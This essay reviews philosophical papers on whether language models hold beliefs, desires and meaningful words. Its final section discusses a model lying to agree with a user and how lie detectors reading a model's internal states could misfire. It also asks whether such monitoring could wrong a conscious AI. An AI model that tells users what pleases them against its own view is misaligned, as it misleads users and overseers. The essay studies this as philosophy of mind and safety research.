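### Beliefs and desires as a package

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They look for evidence of internal representations and of dispositions to act, because nearly every theory of belief and desire appeals to both.

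Their case for representation is the stronger half because it does not depend on a single theory. They argue that models meet conditions from informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories. Some of their evidence concerns how representations work together. In 2025, for example, researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote poetry, it activated features for a rhyming word before writing the line leading up to it. The teleosemantic part is less secure, because showing that training selects weights does not establish whether it selects them to track the world, human beliefs or patterns of words.

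The case for dispositions is weaker. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its behavior. Coding agents seem to fit this description well, since they break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and try again when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein mention several complications, including that the agent's goals come from the user's prompt and that each session starts from a blank slate. Neither of these seems decisive, because an accountant's goals at work come largely from clients, and a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs and desires.

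They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to see all its behavior as serving one set of goals. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the agent that plays chess in one conversation has no interest in the poetry written in another. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe.

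These replies lead to different predictions about the model's activations. Suppose a model tells one user that a medicine is safe and another user that it is dangerous. The state that plays the role of belief should differ between the conversations if each one creates a separate agent, but stay the same if the model is saying what pleases each user. A good measure of belief would therefore help settle whether there is a stable believer.

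Another difficulty comes from the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights usually stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn within a conversation. Its activations could then count as beliefs even if the information stored in its weights did not, although it would be odd for a believer to return to its old beliefs whenever a conversation ended.

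### What the words mean

Whether a system has a mind is a separate question from whether its words are meaningful. Someone who recites a French sentence phonetically, for example, has many beliefs but may not know what the sentence means. Grindrod argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a model's words can be meaningful even if its internal states have no content, because the words belong to an existing language.

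Grindrod supports this with two theories. Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing directly, from its consumers, who rely on information that others have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" but can still use it to refer to him. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. On Millikan's theory, a use of a word is meaningful if the word was reproduced because it had helped speakers and hearers in the past. An ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell a sentence has not used any words, because the history of English had no effect on its path. A language model, however, produces words because of how people have used them.

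Hattiangadi and Schoubye take the opposite view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning, and that language models have no suitable intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she means that. What she said still seems to be false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. If a model produced the same sentence with no intention, nothing would make it about an animal rather than a baseball bat. They extend the argument to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else.

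Grindrod mentions a proposal that later conversation can settle what an ambiguous word referred to. For example, if the next sentence is about wings, "bat" meant the animal. But in Sita's case the later conversation could be entirely about baseball, so the proposal might give the wrong answer.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument also has a weakness. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only of the vector the model starts with. Later layers change it according to the surrounding words. On their account of intention, a speaker need not consciously intend anything, as long as a thought about the animal explains why she said "bat". An activation that represented the animal and caused the model to write the word would seem to come close to meeting this condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that any activation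 represents the animal, on the grounds that training concerns only tokens. Their argument about outputs therefore depends on the dispute about internal states, which Grindrod's argument was meant to avoid.

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate into five positions and adds a sixth. He distinguishes inferential meaning, which relates pieces of text to each other, from reference, which connects text to things.

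| Position | Inferential meaning? | Reference? | What reference depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | – |
| Inference only | Yes | No | – |
| Internal structure | Yes | Yes | A match between the model's internal structure and the world's |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes | Links to other speakers, including through training text |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only for chatbots | Learning from human feedback |
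| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes | Both internal structure and external links |

Søgaard does not discuss Grindrod or Hattiangadi and Schoubye. Grindrod is closest to the view based on communicative chains, but only about outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye belong with "syntax only", since they also reject the idea that inferential roles could give the outputs meaning. The map does not separate outputs from internal states, so it does not show that Grindrod accepts meaning in outputs but doubts it in internal states.

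Søgaard classifies Coelho Mollo and Millière's view as "chatbots only", which is a little too narrow, because they allow that pre-training could produce content about the world in limited domains. Søgaard objects that feedback might leave an already excellent model unchanged, in which case identical copies of the same file would differ in whether they understand language. Coelho Mollo and Millière already accept a similar conclusion about models with identical weights.

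His objection to communicative chains is that they would count too many systems as using words meaningfully. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow periods would still have the required causal link to its training text. Grindrod's use of Millikan helps exclude such models because it requires a model to be sensitive to why people use a word. On this account, a program that uses only the previous word to predict the next does not use words meaningfully.

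### Lies, mistakes and interests

We need to know what a speaker believed to tell a lie from a mistake. Suppose a model outputs the sentence "New York is farther north than Rome," which many people wrongly believe. If it does so because it has the latitudes wrong, it has made a mistake. If it has the latitudes right but gives this answer to agree with the user, it may be lying. If it has no belief about the latitudes and merely produces the likelier sentence, its answer is false but is neither a lie nor the result of a mistaken belief.

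If a lie detector read common opinion instead of the model's own view, it would report a lie when the model correctly said that Rome was farther north, because that statement conflicts with common opinion. It would also miss the lie when the model said the opposite to please the user. Tests that use only uncontroversial facts would not reveal the problem, because common opinion is correct about those facts.

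Even an accurate reading of the model's view would not be enough to show that the model is lying. Its output would also conflict with its view if a user asked for a story set in a world with different geography, or if a later part of the network lost the information. A lie involves an aim, so researchers would also need evidence about the model's goals. They could check, for example, whether the conflict appears mainly when a false answer would earn a higher rating.

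Claims that a system has interests usually also presuppose representation. On one influential view, harming someone means frustrating their desires, and a desire can be frustrated only if it is about something. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a system may also need to be conscious to be harmed. Representing a goal is certainly not enough, since a thermostat represents a target temperature and we don't wrong it by opening a window. An interest in avoiding pain may not require representation, if pain can be bad without being about anything.

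Chalmers thinks it would be harder to log a system's conscious states than its beliefs and goals, because researchers would also need a theory of how physical or computational processes give rise to consciousness. He adds that if future AI systems are conscious and fully rational, they may have rights similar to people's, possibly including a right to privacy. Reading such a system's thoughts to check whether it was lying could violate that right, and people would have to weigh the violation against the harm they hoped to prevent.
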